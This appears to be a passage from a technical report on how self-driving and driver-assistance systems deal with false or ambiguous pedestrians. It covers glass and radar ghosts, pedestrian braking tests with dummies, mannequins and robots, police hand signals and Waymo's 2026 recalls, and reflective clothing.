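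*Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested a lidar detector on 102 frames recorded around glass. With the better of two ordinary ways of processing the signal, the detector reported 67.9% of the ghosts as pedestrians. The researchers then trained software to use the complete record of returning light, instead of only its strongest peaks, and label each peak as an object, glass, a ghost or noise. When they deleted the peaks labelled as ghosts before running the detector, the share of ghosts reported as pedestrians fell to 1.34%.

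This is a large improvement, but the measure counts only ghosts, not real people whom the software might delete by mistake. Such deletions are a serious concern because of how the researchers labelled their training data. They first mapped each scene, then automatically labelled a point as a ghost if it was behind glass and too far from anything on the map. A real person who walked behind the glass after the mapping would fit that rule, though experts reviewed the labels and may have caught such cases. Most developers could not use the method without new hardware access, because commercial lidars normally output only the finished points.

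Reflections can also create ghost objects in radar data, even when the reflecting surface does not look like a mirror. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020) lists parked cars, buildings, kerbstones and guardrails as reflectors. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (2024) contains about 100,000 labelled ghost points and 600,000 points from real objects, mainly pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers chose scenes in which reflections occur, so an ordinary street should produce fewer ghost points.

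These differences affect how much a developer can rely on agreement between sensors. If a camera detects a person on a billboard and lidar detects only a flat board, the disagreement shows that the person is a picture. If radar detects a person inside a brick wall, the camera can show that only the wall is visible. But glass reflects visible light and lidar pulses in much the same way, so the camera and lidar may both detect a person who is not there, and their agreement is not independent confirmation.

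More depth data may also make a decision worse if the software cannot identify unreliable measurements. *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general-purpose AI models on 14,140 questions about scenes with mirrors and other reflective surfaces. The best model answered 40.1% correctly, while people scored 85.0% to 90.7%. For one smaller model, adding a depth map reduced accuracy on questions about collision risk from 52.6% to 36.0%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

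People, by contrast, did better with depth maps than without, so the maps contained useful information. The study used still images and question-answering models rather than detectors built for driving, so its scores are weak evidence of how often a car would make the same mistake.

A driving system should not delete every reflection it recognises, because a reflection can reveal someone hidden from direct view. Drivers use roadside mirrors to see round blind corners, and a shop window can show a cyclist behind a parked van. The radar recordings include people who had moved out of direct sight. Software that correctly identifies a reflection can remove the person from the false position and still allow for someone about to appear from another direction.

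### Ghost detections and other false positives

Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, take the word "ghost" from radar and apply it more broadly, to camera detections unrelated to any pedestrian, such as a box around a tree or a post. They distinguish ghosts from boxes that are centred on a real pedestrian but are the wrong size, and from boxes that overlap a pedestrian but fit badly. An extra box on a real pedestrian does less harm than a ghost, since the car may need to brake for that person anyway.

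They trained four designs of detector 11 times each and tested all 44 on CityPersons images. The test paid special attention to 348 clearly visible people in the foreground, roughly within 22 metres. This is the distance they calculated for an emergency stop from 30 km/h on a road with poor grip:

2 + 4 + 12 + 4 = 22 metres.

The first two figures are a safety margin and the distance from the car's rear axle to its front. The others allow for braking and the system's reaction time.

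For each detector, Feifel and colleagues chose the highest confidence threshold that minimized the number of missed foreground pedestrians. No detector missed more than one of them (0.29%). At these thresholds, the best detector produced 0.48 ghost detections per image. With a camera taking 30 images a second, that would be about 14 ghost detections a second, and the tracker and the other sensors would have to prevent the car from braking for them.

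Even this figure probably leaves out most pictures of people, because CityPersons places them in ignore regions, and Feifel and colleagues exclude ignored detections from their categories. The detectors are also older than the paper's November 2025 date suggests, since the text has a 2022 copyright date.

The comparison between designs is more useful. The design that achieved 0.48 had the worst average score of the four on the standard benchmark. That score combines results at several thresholds, including some that would miss too many nearby people to be safe. A developer who chose a detector by its benchmark score could therefore get one that makes the car brake unnecessarily more often when set to protect people close to the car.

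### The cost of each error

Braking for a picture can cause a crash. Suppose an automated car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 7 m/s² because of a bus advertisement. The driver behind follows one second back, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first at about 35 km/h. With a two-second gap, the cars would not collide.

Misread images can affect a car's speed in practice. Nassi and colleagues describe a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a halt. It is harder to establish how often pictures of people cause rear-end crashes, because the published federal crash reports omit the labels the software gave to what it detected.

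The opposite error is to mistake a real person for a picture. In the same example, the car might then hit the person, who has no vehicle body to protect them, at the full 50 km/h. Such an error is usually much worse than a needless stop. But a car in a city may pass hundreds of advertisements for every person standing in front of an advertisement, so even a small false-alarm rate could make the car unusable.

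According to Braun and colleagues, a driver-assistance system can be acceptable if it detects about 90% of people and gives essentially no false alarms. This is reasonable only because a human driver can notice the other 10%. A driverless car has no such backup, so its developers cannot accept more missed people in exchange for fewer false alarms. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking also relied on an attentive operator.

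### Testing the rule "ignore flat people"

A simple way to avoid braking for posters is to ignore any person whom lidar measures as flat. The rule would work for the runner on the bus, as long as the car still treated the bus as an obstacle. It would work less well for someone standing in front of a billboard.

Suppose a woman waits half a metre in front of a billboard and her body fills half of the detector's box. Half of the lidar points in the box then come from the billboard, so the average distance of all the points from the billboard is only 25 centimetres. Software that compared average depths and allowed 30 centimetres for error would treat her as part of the picture. Software that looked for the nearest group of points would avoid this mistake, at least when she is close enough for the lidar to record several points on her body.

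The software could also delete the woman's box before it checks depth. Detectors often produce several boxes for one person, so developers use non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it too much. Suppose the woman's box measures 60 by 170 pixels and lies entirely within the 80-by-200 box of a model on the billboard. The overlap is 64% of the total area the two boxes cover, above the 50% limit that Braun and colleagues used. If the model has the higher score, the software deletes the woman's box. It then measures the model as flat and ignores the model too. Checking depth before deleting boxes would prevent this.

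A rule that ignores flat people can fail in two ways around glass. A lidar pulse may return from a dirty or steeply angled pane without reaching the man behind it, so the software measures a flat surface and ignores him. A person's reflection in a clean window has the depth of a real body, so the vehicle would brake for it.

Ignoring everyone behind glass would be unsafe. Although a shopper inside a closed shop cannot walk through the window, someone behind the side panel of a bus shelter can be in the road within a second or two, and a passenger at a glass door may be about to step out. Benchmarks offer developers little guidance on these cases. EuroCity Persons excludes people behind glass from scoring, while Caltech, an older dataset, labels someone walking through an enclosed bridge above the street as an ordinary person, according to Huang and colleagues.

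People can also be hidden behind flat objects they are carrying. If a man crosses the road holding a large framed poster in front of him, the lidar may detect a flat surface and the camera may capture a picture of somebody else, leaving only his legs and his movement to show that he is there.

A safer rule would require more than flatness. The software could dismiss a figure as a picture only if the same flat surface continued beyond its outline, nothing stood in front of it, and the figure stayed fixed to that surface over several frames. The man with the poster would fail the first test, because the surface ends at the frame and his legs are below it. The woman at the billboard would fail the second. Neither test settles the case of someone behind a glass door, where the software would have to determine whether the door can open and whether the person is moving toward it.

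## Mannequins, statues, test dummies and robots

Unlike a picture of a person, a shop mannequin that has blown over into a lane takes up room on the road, and a car should avoid hitting it however its software classifies it. Statues, robots and the dummies engineers use to test automatic braking are also solid, and many are about the size of a person.

A car passes a pedestrian braking test by stopping for a dummy. The US standard, set out in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a car to brake when "a collision with a pedestrian is imminent". But the performance test checks only whether the car hits a "pedestrian test mannequin", so a car that recognized the mannequin and braked only for people would fail. The standard's definitions include the mannequin but not "pedestrian".

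### What a test dummy must look like

The international standard for these dummies is ISO 19206-2, *Road vehicles* (2018). A dummy has to resemble a person to the car's sensors, but it must not endanger the car or the test staff when the car hits it. The standard covers the dummy's appearance, radar reflection and heat, and the moving platform that carries it.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) takes the dummy's dimensions, leg movements and sensor limits from ISO 19206-2. These are the main requirements:

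| Feature | US requirement |
|---|---|
| Size | An average adult man, or a child aged 6 to 7 |
| Head | Printed black hair, with no eyes, nose, mouth or ears |
| Colours | Skin-coloured face, neck and hands, black top, blue legs, black feet |
| Arms | Adjustable beforehand, still during the test |
| Legs | Swing in time with the dummy's forward movement |
| Infrared | Reflects within set limits |
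| Radar | Reflects roughly as a person of the same size does from the side or behind |

The legs have to move because radar measures speed as well as distance. An object moving towards the radar at speed v shifts the frequency of the returning wave by

2 × v ÷ λ,

where λ is the wavelength, about 3.9 millimetres for a typical car radar. Someone walking towards the car at 1.4 metres per second produces a shift of about 720 hertz. At the same moment, one foot is still on the ground while the other may be swinging forward at three times walking speed, so the person's whole body produces shifts from zero to about 2,200 hertz. A rigid dummy on a moving platform would produce a single shift, as a rolling suitcase does.

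The US rule limits how the dummy reflects infrared light but does not specify how warm it must be. A thermal camera would be one of the better ways to tell a person from a mannequin. However, a car that used one to ignore cold figures might hit an unheated dummy and fail the test.

### The US braking rule in late 2026

The US standard, as it read in August 2026, applies only to cars built from September 2029. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to September 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers. The change is still a proposal, open for public comment, although the title of the announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes it sound final. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

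The agency wants the extension because, in preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calling the extension "an unnecessary delay". The group found it especially puzzling because the government is also trying to speed up the introduction of automated vehicles, which depend on automatic braking.

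The agency is also asking for evidence on needless braking. Several carmakers argued in response to the original proposal that stopping for a vehicle ahead from higher speeds would cause more false alarms. NHTSA replied that many cars already earn full marks in similar tests by Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme.

The standard includes two tests for needless braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used at roadworks, and in the other it drives between two stationary dummy cars. Neither test includes a human-shaped object, so a car that braked for every statue beside the road could pass both.

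### What a pass shows about real people

Stopping for the dummy shows that a car's sensors, software and brakes can work together in time. How far the result applies to real people depends partly on how closely the test resembles a street. Under the US standard, the track is dry and almost level, there is no rain or fog, and nothing stands within 7.4 metres of the car's path except what the test requires. A figure against an empty background is much easier to detect than one among parked cars and shopfronts.

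The tests also don't cover streets lit by lamps, which might have 10 lux. Daylight tests need at least 2,000 lux, and dark tests allow at most 0.2 lux, about as bright as a full moon. A car that passes in the dark should usually pass under street lamps too, but lamps also create glare and hard shadows, which neither test includes.

Small changes in test conditions can affect pedestrian detection. Hsu, in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, tested eleven cars at 40 km/h on a track without street lighting. The test pedestrian crossed from either side, stood facing away or walked away from the car, and the collision warning showed whether the car had detected it. Results at night with high beams resembled those in daylight, but other night-time results varied considerably. Some cars took longer to detect the test pedestrian when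 it was not crossing. No pattern held across all eleven cars, so a pass in one set of conditions is weak evidence that even the same car would pass in another.

A pass also covers only a few kinds of people. Neither dummy in the standard uses a wheelchair, rides a scooter or pushes a bicycle, although the Thatcham track test described earlier shows that engineers can build one with a bicycle. A proposal for the agency's safety ratings would add a smaller child dummy. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Eyes Pedestrian Braking Scores for New Cars*, reversing cars would have to avoid dummies of an adult and a two-year-old in all 20 test conditions, with one trial in each.

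Twenty trials sounds strict, but a car that failed one trial in ten at random would still pass all of them with a probability of

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

Testers would need about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than one trial in a hundred. The track tests can reveal a poor system, but they cannot show that a good one is reliable enough for a driverless car.

### How steady is the dummy's radar signature?

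The dummy itself may also vary. Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, measured how strongly an adult and a child dummy reflected radar. Over ten sessions, a robotic cart carrying two car radars approached each dummy from four directions, moving from 40 metres away to 4 metres. The team took the dummies apart between sessions. They later repeated the series with the radars at three heights instead of one.

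ISO 19206-2 gives example upper and lower limits for a person-like reflection. The table shows the lowest share of measurements within those limits in any session. The highest share was 100% in every row.

| Dummy | Lowest share, one radar height | Lowest share, three heights |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, side-on | 84% | 100% |
| Adult, facing away | 24% | 67% |
| Adult, facing the radar | 7% | 35% |
| Child, any direction | 47% | 57% |

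Radar measurements of the adult dummy varied least from the side, which faces the car when the dummy crosses the road. They varied more from the front and back, and the back faces the car when the dummy walks ahead in the same direction. Two identical cars might therefore get different results when approaching the dummy from behind, depending on how someone had assembled it.

Rossman and colleagues attribute the variation to the dummies, because the radars gave steady readings from metal reflectors of known size. Reflections from the ground probably contributed too. Averaged over both radars and all directions, the share of the adult dummy's readings within the limits rose from 86% with one radar height to 97% with three, and changing the radar's height does not change the dummy. The child dummy's average barely changed, from 94% to 93%.

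The limits are also only an example from one unnamed radar. Under ISO 19206-2, engineers should derive limits for each model of radar by measuring real people, so a reading outside the example limits does not prove that the dummy is unlike a person. The dummies also stood still, so the study did not check the signature of the moving legs. The effect on braking may be small because, as Hsu notes, pedestrian detection relies mostly on cameras.

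Engineers could compare dummies and people more directly by placing both in the same positions and counting how often the same detector missed each. They could do this without risk by recording the people from a stationary car.

### Could a system learn the dummy?

The test dummy always wears a black top and blue trousers, has no face, and appears on an empty track. A detector could learn to recognise it by any of these cues without getting better at recognising people.

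*Zeus* (Burnett, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes the University of Toronto car that won the second year of a student self-driving competition, in which vehicles had to stop for dummies at crosswalks. The student team bought a replica of the competition's dummy, photographed it on private roads and added more than 2,000 of the images to its detector's training data. The team had 15,000 pedestrian and car images in total, so if that figure includes the dummy images, they made up more than an eighth of the set.

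This was sensible preparation for a competition. It shows how easily a developer could do the same, though it is not evidence that carmakers do. NHTSA aims to buy its test cars on the open market without telling the manufacturer, which prevents a company from submitting a specially prepared car. But this practice would not reveal that a company had trained every car it sold on images of the dummy.

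Such training does little harm if the detector also learns from enough real people. A tester could dress the dummy in a red coat and a hat. If the car then stopped much less reliably, its detector had probably learned to recognise the standard outfit. Regulators fix the dummy's colours because they want every laboratory to get the same result. They could keep the standard dummy for the pass mark and use varied ones, unannounced, as an additional check.

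### Public tests with child-sized mannequins

Journalists and campaigners such as the Dawn Project, a group critical of Tesla's driving software, have run their own tests with child-sized mannequins. A video of a car hitting a mannequin rarely shows whether the detector missed the mannequin or the software detected it but planned badly, as in the Daily Beast test drive described earlier.

A car should not drive into a solid object a metre tall, so a manufacturer whose car hit a mannequin standing in its lane would have a poor defence in saying that the software had correctly recognised it as a mannequin rather than a child. Relying on that distinction would also require great confidence in the label, because mistaking a real child for a mannequin could be fatal.

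A better objection is that the mannequin may appear too close for the car to stop. A car travelling at 40 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop. If someone pushes a mannequin out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, a collision shows only that the car was going too fast to stop in that distance. Anyone judging such a test therefore needs to know the car's speed, the distance at which the mannequin became visible and the number of runs, including any that the organisers did not publish. The software's detection log would be more useful than the video.

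### Mannequins and statues on the street

Outside a test track, developers have to decide how to label mannequins and statues. CityPersons annotators marked them as ignore regions but probably missed some. According to Zhang and colleagues, a labelling tool used outlines from an earlier project to show the annotators each real person in turn, but the annotators had to search the whole image for fake people. A mannequin they overlooked has no ignore region, so training may treat it as background.

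The opposite choice is to label mannequins as adult pedestrians. Developers could also treat them as background or create a separate class.

| Label for a mannequin | What the detector learns | Score if it reports a person | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore region | Nothing about mannequins | Not counted | Hides how often a car would yield to one |
| Adult pedestrian | To report mannequins as people | Correct | More needless yielding |
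| Background | To reject some human shapes | False positive | May miss people who stand still |
| Separate class | The difference, given enough examples | Usually a false positive | Examples are rare |

For a car, "adult pedestrian" is the safest of the four labels and the only one that fits the braking tests. A team that labelled mannequins as background would train its detector to ignore the shape the car must stop for on the test track.

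The extra yielding may also be less of a problem than it seems. A car should not brake for a mannequin or a shopper behind a shop window, because both are behind glass and away from the road. The planner can therefore make the right decision without telling them apart.

Figures beside a crossing are harder to handle, because a real person there would have priority. If the detector labels a bronze statue at the kerb next to a crosswalk as a pedestrian, a car that waits for it to cross will wait forever. In the competition that Burnett and colleagues entered, cars had to drive on once a pedestrian had stood still for more than five seconds. This rule gets the car past a statue after a short delay. It is also acceptable for a person who is standing and talking, as long as the car pulls away slowly and keeps monitoring them.

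A developer could mark a permanent statue on the car's map so that the software ignores it. The software should ignore only detections that match the statue's recorded shape and position, and should treat any second figure as a person. If it ignored everything within a metre of the statue, it would also ignore a child climbing down from the plinth. A street performer painted silver and posing as a statue should also count as a person. Limiting how long the car responds to him while he is still works better than labelling him a statue, because the car reacts again as soon as he moves.

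### Delivery robots and humanoid robots

Some American states give delivery robots the legal status of pedestrians, but few detectors have a class for them. Autoware would probably label a knee-high delivery robot "unknown", so by default the planner would not receive its speed. Even though nobody is inside the robot, omitting its speed is serious, because at Virginia's limit of 10 mph it covers 13 metres in three seconds.

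A robot is also heavy enough to injure people nearby. Pennsylvania allows robots of up to 550 pounds, or about 250 kilograms, before loading. Suppose a car weighing 1,800 kilograms hits a stationary one at 50 km/h and pushes it along. Their shared speed just after the impact is

1,800 × 50 ÷ (1,800 + 250) ≈ 44 km/h.

The car would lose only about 6 km/h, so its passengers would probably be unhurt, but the robot would move down the street at 44 km/h, possibly towards a crowded pavement. The car should therefore steer around the robot or brake early, as it would for any large obstacle.

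A car's detector can rarely classify an object with certainty. If it could, the car could reasonably brake less sharply for a robot than for a child in an emergency where hard braking puts its passengers at risk. If hitting a child is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary emergency stop, the car should make the stop whenever the probability that the object is a child exceeds 1%. It should therefore brake less sharply for a small, low shape only if the detector puts the probability that it is a robot above 99%, and the detector's confidence scores are accurate at that level.

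A separate robot class would mainly help an automated vehicle predict a robot's movement and apply local rules on priority. Developers would have to keep adding examples as new designs appeared. A robot detection should never cancel a nearby detection of a person, since children may crouch beside a robot or try to ride on it.

Humanoid robots walk on two legs and can be as tall as an adult, so a detector trained on people will probably label many of them pedestrians. This is reasonable because the test dummy in the US standard is a faceless, human-shaped machine with motorised legs, and a car that failed to brake for a humanoid robot might also fail to brake for the dummy. However, a robot whose battery runs out may stand in the middle of a crossing for an hour. The car then needs a way to pass slowly or call for remote help, as it would for a person who could not move.

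If an automated car hits a robot, investigators will need the car's own recordings as well as the federal crash report to learn whether the car failed to detect the robot, misclassified it, or identified it correctly but predicted the wrong path for it.

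## Police officers, flaggers and road workers

A police officer standing in a junction is clearly a pedestrian. A car that labels her as one will probably avoid hitting her, but it may still fail to stop when she raises her hand. It could make the same mistake with a flagger, a worker who stops and releases traffic at roadworks. Police officers and flaggers are both signallers, people with authority to direct traffic, so a car has to obey them as well as avoid them.

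### What Article 6 requires

Article 6 of the Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* requires road users to promptly obey all instructions from authorised officials directing traffic. These instructions override signs, traffic lights, road markings and traffic rules. The officials must be easy to identify at a distance, day and night.

The article also recommends three signals for countries to adopt in their own laws:

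| Signal | Who must stop | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Arm raised upright | Everyone | Drivers who can no longer stop safely, and drivers already in the junction |
| One or both arms stretched out sideways | Anyone whose path would cut across the line of the arms, including drivers in front of or behind the official | None |
| Swinging red light | Anyone the light points towards | None |

All three mean "stop". The article recommends no signal for "go", so a developer has to look for one in each country's law. The United States has not joined the convention, but its state laws also require drivers to obey police officers directing traffic.

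The sideways signal is difficult for software because its meaning depends on where the car is. An officer who faces north with both arms out stops cars coming from the north and south, but not those from the east and west. The software therefore has to measure which way she is facing. *nuScenes* reports that a lidar detector misjudged the direction pedestrians faced by 21 degrees on average and a camera-only detector by 73 degrees, where guessing would give about 90. An error of 21 degrees matters little at a right-angled crossroads but could make the software misread the signal where roads meet at 60 degrees. Both detectors date from about 2019, and outstretched arms should make an officer's direction easier to measure than most people's.

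After giving the sideways signal, the official may lower her arms, but the cars she has stopped must keep waiting. Software that reports only her current posture would report no signal.

### From a person to a command

To obey a signaller, the software has to detect a person, judge whether that person has authority, read the gesture and decide whom it addresses. If each step were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all four would be right

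0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of the time. A car can repeat the process many times while it approaches, which corrects some errors. It does not correct those with a lasting cause, such as an officer in plain clothes.

An automated car can judge whether someone has authority to direct traffic by their uniform, tools, position and behaviour, but any one of these can mislead. A worker shovelling asphalt wears the same jacket as the flagger and stands beside the same cones. A bystander waving to a friend across the street may make much the same gesture as an officer waving cars forward. The best evidence is probably how other drivers respond, because drivers who stop and start on someone's gestures have accepted that person's authority. But the car needs several seconds to observe this, and if it is the first to arrive, it may have no other drivers to observe.

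Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a robotaxi should do if somebody who is not an officer waves it through a red light. As with telling a robot from a child, the answer depends on how much harm each mistake could do, so one confidence threshold for all gestures would be a poor design. Wrongly obeying a "stop" signal usually causes only a short delay, but wrongly ignoring one could be disastrous if an officer is holding traffic back from an injured person. The car should therefore stop even when the signal is probably not official. For a "go" signal at a red light, wrongly obeying is usually the more dangerous mistake, so the car should be almost certain the signal is official before it moves.

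Under this rule, a prankster could stop a robotaxi by raising a hand. Pranksters can already stop one by standing in front of it, so the rule adds little to the problem.

Article 6 settles conflicts between an officer and a traffic light, but not between two officers who give different signals. The cautious choice is to obey the officer signalling "stop". Hogan raises another conflict, in which police direct a robotaxi on to a highway it is not allowed to use. The car should probably stop where it blocks as little as possible and call its remote staff.

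### Occupation or role

The nuScenes benchmark merges police officers and construction workers into "pedestrian", so a system earns no credit for recognising that someone is directing traffic. The benchmark also leaves out police cars and ambulances.

Separate scoring would not have solved the problem, because both labels describe an occupation. Argoverse 2 has a class called "official signaler", which describes what someone is doing. The difference matters in ordinary situations:

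| Person | Occupation label | Directing traffic now? | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer waving cars through a junction | Police officer | Yes | Obey |
| Officer crossing the road with a coffee | Police officer | No | Give way as to any pedestrian |
| Flagger holding up a stop sign | Construction worker | Yes | Obey |
| Worker digging beside the lane | Construction worker | No | Pass slowly and leave room |
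| Driver waving traffic away from a crash | None | Yes, unofficially | Stop if he signals "stop", but check before accepting "go" |

A separate class for people directing traffic also has a weakness, because an officer's label has to change from "signaller" to "pedestrian" when she finishes and walks back to the pavement. A system that discards an object's history at each reclassification, as Uber's did in Tempe, would briefly have no recorded speed for her while she was crossing a junction with moving traffic.

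The software can avoid this by recording whether the officer is directing traffic as a separate attribute, which can also be marked uncertain. She remains a pedestrian throughout, with the same track and motion model. Her occupation is still useful evidence, since an officer who is standing still is more likely than a passer-by to start directing traffic, but the software should not treat it as proof that she is doing so.

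### How well software reads gestures

*RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) tested a gesture recogniser on CTPGesture, a dataset of about two and a half hours of labelled video showing Chinese police signals. The video includes eight commands, such as "stop", "left turn" and "pull over", and periods with no gesture.

For each frame, existing software first locates 17 points on the body and gives each a confidence score. The recogniser gives less weight to low-scoring points, which matters most for the elbows and wrists. It then combines the latest 32 frames, or 2.1 seconds of video, with a simple summary of the colours in the image. It uses no later frames, because a car on the road would not have them. During training, the researchers added a penalty for mistaking "stop" for a command to move.

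The recogniser was right 93.3% of the time. Always outputting "no gesture" would have been right 56.6% of the time, because most of the video shows no command. A simpler network with similarly adjusted confidence scores reached 93.0%, so the special design added little on clear video.

The recogniser performed worst on "stop". It identified 91.0% of the "stop" examples and labelled 8.5% "no gesture". About one in five of its "stop" reports was wrong. Li and colleagues consider it important that most missed stops became "no gesture" rather than a command to move. That error matters less at a red light, where the car would wait anyway, but at a green light the car would follow the signal and drive into the junction, just as if the officer had waved it on.

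The figures for "stop" also come from little video. The test's 513 examples cover only about two and a quarter minutes in total, because each began four frames after the one before.

When the recogniser gave no answer for the least certain 10% of examples, its error rate on the rest was 3.2%, compared with 6.7% for all of them. In those uncertain cases, a car could slow down while it waits for a clearer view. To simulate poor light, the researchers darkened frames from three test videos and ran the whole process again. The recogniser's F1 score, which combines missed commands with false ones, was 81.0 out of 100, compared with 91.7 on the full test.

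Real officers may be harder to read than the people in the recordings. Huang and colleagues describe the videos in a dataset called TPGR as imitations of police signals, some filmed indoors or on pavements. TPGR is probably the same material as CTPGesture, since it has the same eight signals and almost all of its videos have the same unusual square format. Its labels mark each signal as starting later than it does, to give software time to collect evidence. If CTPGesture keeps those labels, the average delay of 0.15 seconds that Li and colleagues report understates the real delay.

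Huang and colleagues knew of no other public dataset of police gestures, although *Gesture Matters* (2026) cites one called TCG, which records signals as three-dimensional body poses. *Gesture Matters* also proposes four classes of gesture for ordinary pedestrians and finds that real-world examples of these are scarce too.

*Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025) includes video of police at real junctions, which the researchers filmed while driving around a town during a bicycle race. The scenes range from one idle officer beside a few cones to several officers guiding cars around parked police vehicles. The researchers released this video without labels, so it cannot be used to measure accuracy until someone adds them. Their other dataset shows a single actor gesturing at a fixed camera.

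The 93.3% figure also covers only one of the four steps. Everyone in the CTPGesture videos plays a police officer directing the viewer, so the recogniser never has to reject a bystander or decide whether a signal is meant for the next lane.

### Waymo's hand-signal recall

In November 2026 Waymo recalled 4,488 robotaxis, apparently its whole fleet, over their response to people directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a robotaxi obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report on the official notice, describes the fault as failing to stay stopped after stopping for a hand signal. The fault affected software that predates a 17 September update.

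The cars had therefore detected the officer, treated her as someone to obey and interpreted her gesture correctly, but they lacked a reliable way to keep following a command. A 12-metre bus passing at 20 km/h hides an officer for about 2.2 seconds, slightly longer than the 2.1 seconds of video that RSC-GestureNet uses. Waymo's software may work quite differently, but any recogniser that relies on such a short stretch of video needs a separate record of the last command.

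That record should last until the signaller releases the car, even if she lowers her arm or disappears from view first. The record also needs another way to end, because an officer may leave without releasing the car once the traffic lights are working again. If the car has not detected her for half a minute, it could prompt its remote staff to decide whether it should proceed.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall, but a completed update is weak evidence that the fault is gone. Claims Journal also reports that NHTSA is investigating why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights, mostly after the company said it had deployed a fix.

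An earlier crash may have involved a different mistake. In May 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a junction where police were directing traffic. According to a report to NHTSA, it stopped, waited for the cross traffic to clear and drove into the junction, where it and a passenger car collided. Nobody reported an injury. If the car moved because it detected a gap, it was following the rule for a junction without signals, but drivers must wait for the officer's signal when police are directing traffic. This may or may not be the collision that led to the recall.

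Claims Journal describes the recall as covering manual commands from "law enforcement or other emergency personnel". A perception requirement that copied this wording would cover firefighters but not flaggers at roadworks.

Some official signals come from vehicles rather than people on foot. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers held back traffic on Interstate 280 with their patrol cars while others cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a Waymo car edging towards an opening beside the patrol cars until the officers closed it. Even perfect recognition of people and gestures would not have helped, because the officers were signalling with their patrol cars.

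### Road workers and closed lanes

Most road workers do not direct traffic, and a car's main duty is to stay out of the area where they are working. Waymo filed a recall in July 2026 because its cars had driven at speed into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

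*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem continued, with eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said that none caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from driving on freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety" and citing the workers in the closed lanes. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed a second recall. In late November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

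Recognising the closed lane would protect workers better than improved detection of the workers themselves. At 65 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 60 metres to stop, and a truck may hide a worker until the car is closer than that. A requirement to detect pedestrians at 50 metres, like the one quoted earlier for city crossings, would therefore be inadequate on a freeway. The cones and signs that close the lane are visible from much farther away.

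### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

Road workers and many emergency staff wear retroreflective material, which looks bright to drivers because it reflects their headlights back towards them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, tested whether the material also helps automatic braking. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes how three 2023 vehicle models approached an adult dummy at 25 mph as it crossed their path in the dark.

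The dummy wore black clothing, a reflective jacket with black trousers, black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothing. The table shows the average reduction in speed with low-beam headlights. A figure of 0% means the car did not slow.

| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
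| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all runs, including some with high beams, the Honda hit the dummy 84% of the time, the Mazda hit it 88% of the time, and the Subaru hit it once.

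Neither the Honda nor the Mazda ever slowed for the reflective strips, which help human drivers recognise a walking person by showing how the limbs move. IIHS does not know why the systems failed. The jacket made the Mazda brake harder on an unlit road than black clothing did, but the Honda did not respond to the jacket even under 20 lux, the level of crosswalk lighting that federal guidance recommends.

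The Subaru's results suggest that carmakers can solve the problem. The tests covered only three models, all with systems designed to assist a driver, so they do not show how common the problem is. A robotaxi with lidar might do much better. The strips resembled those on a road worker's outfit, but they were on black cloth instead of fluorescent orange or yellow.

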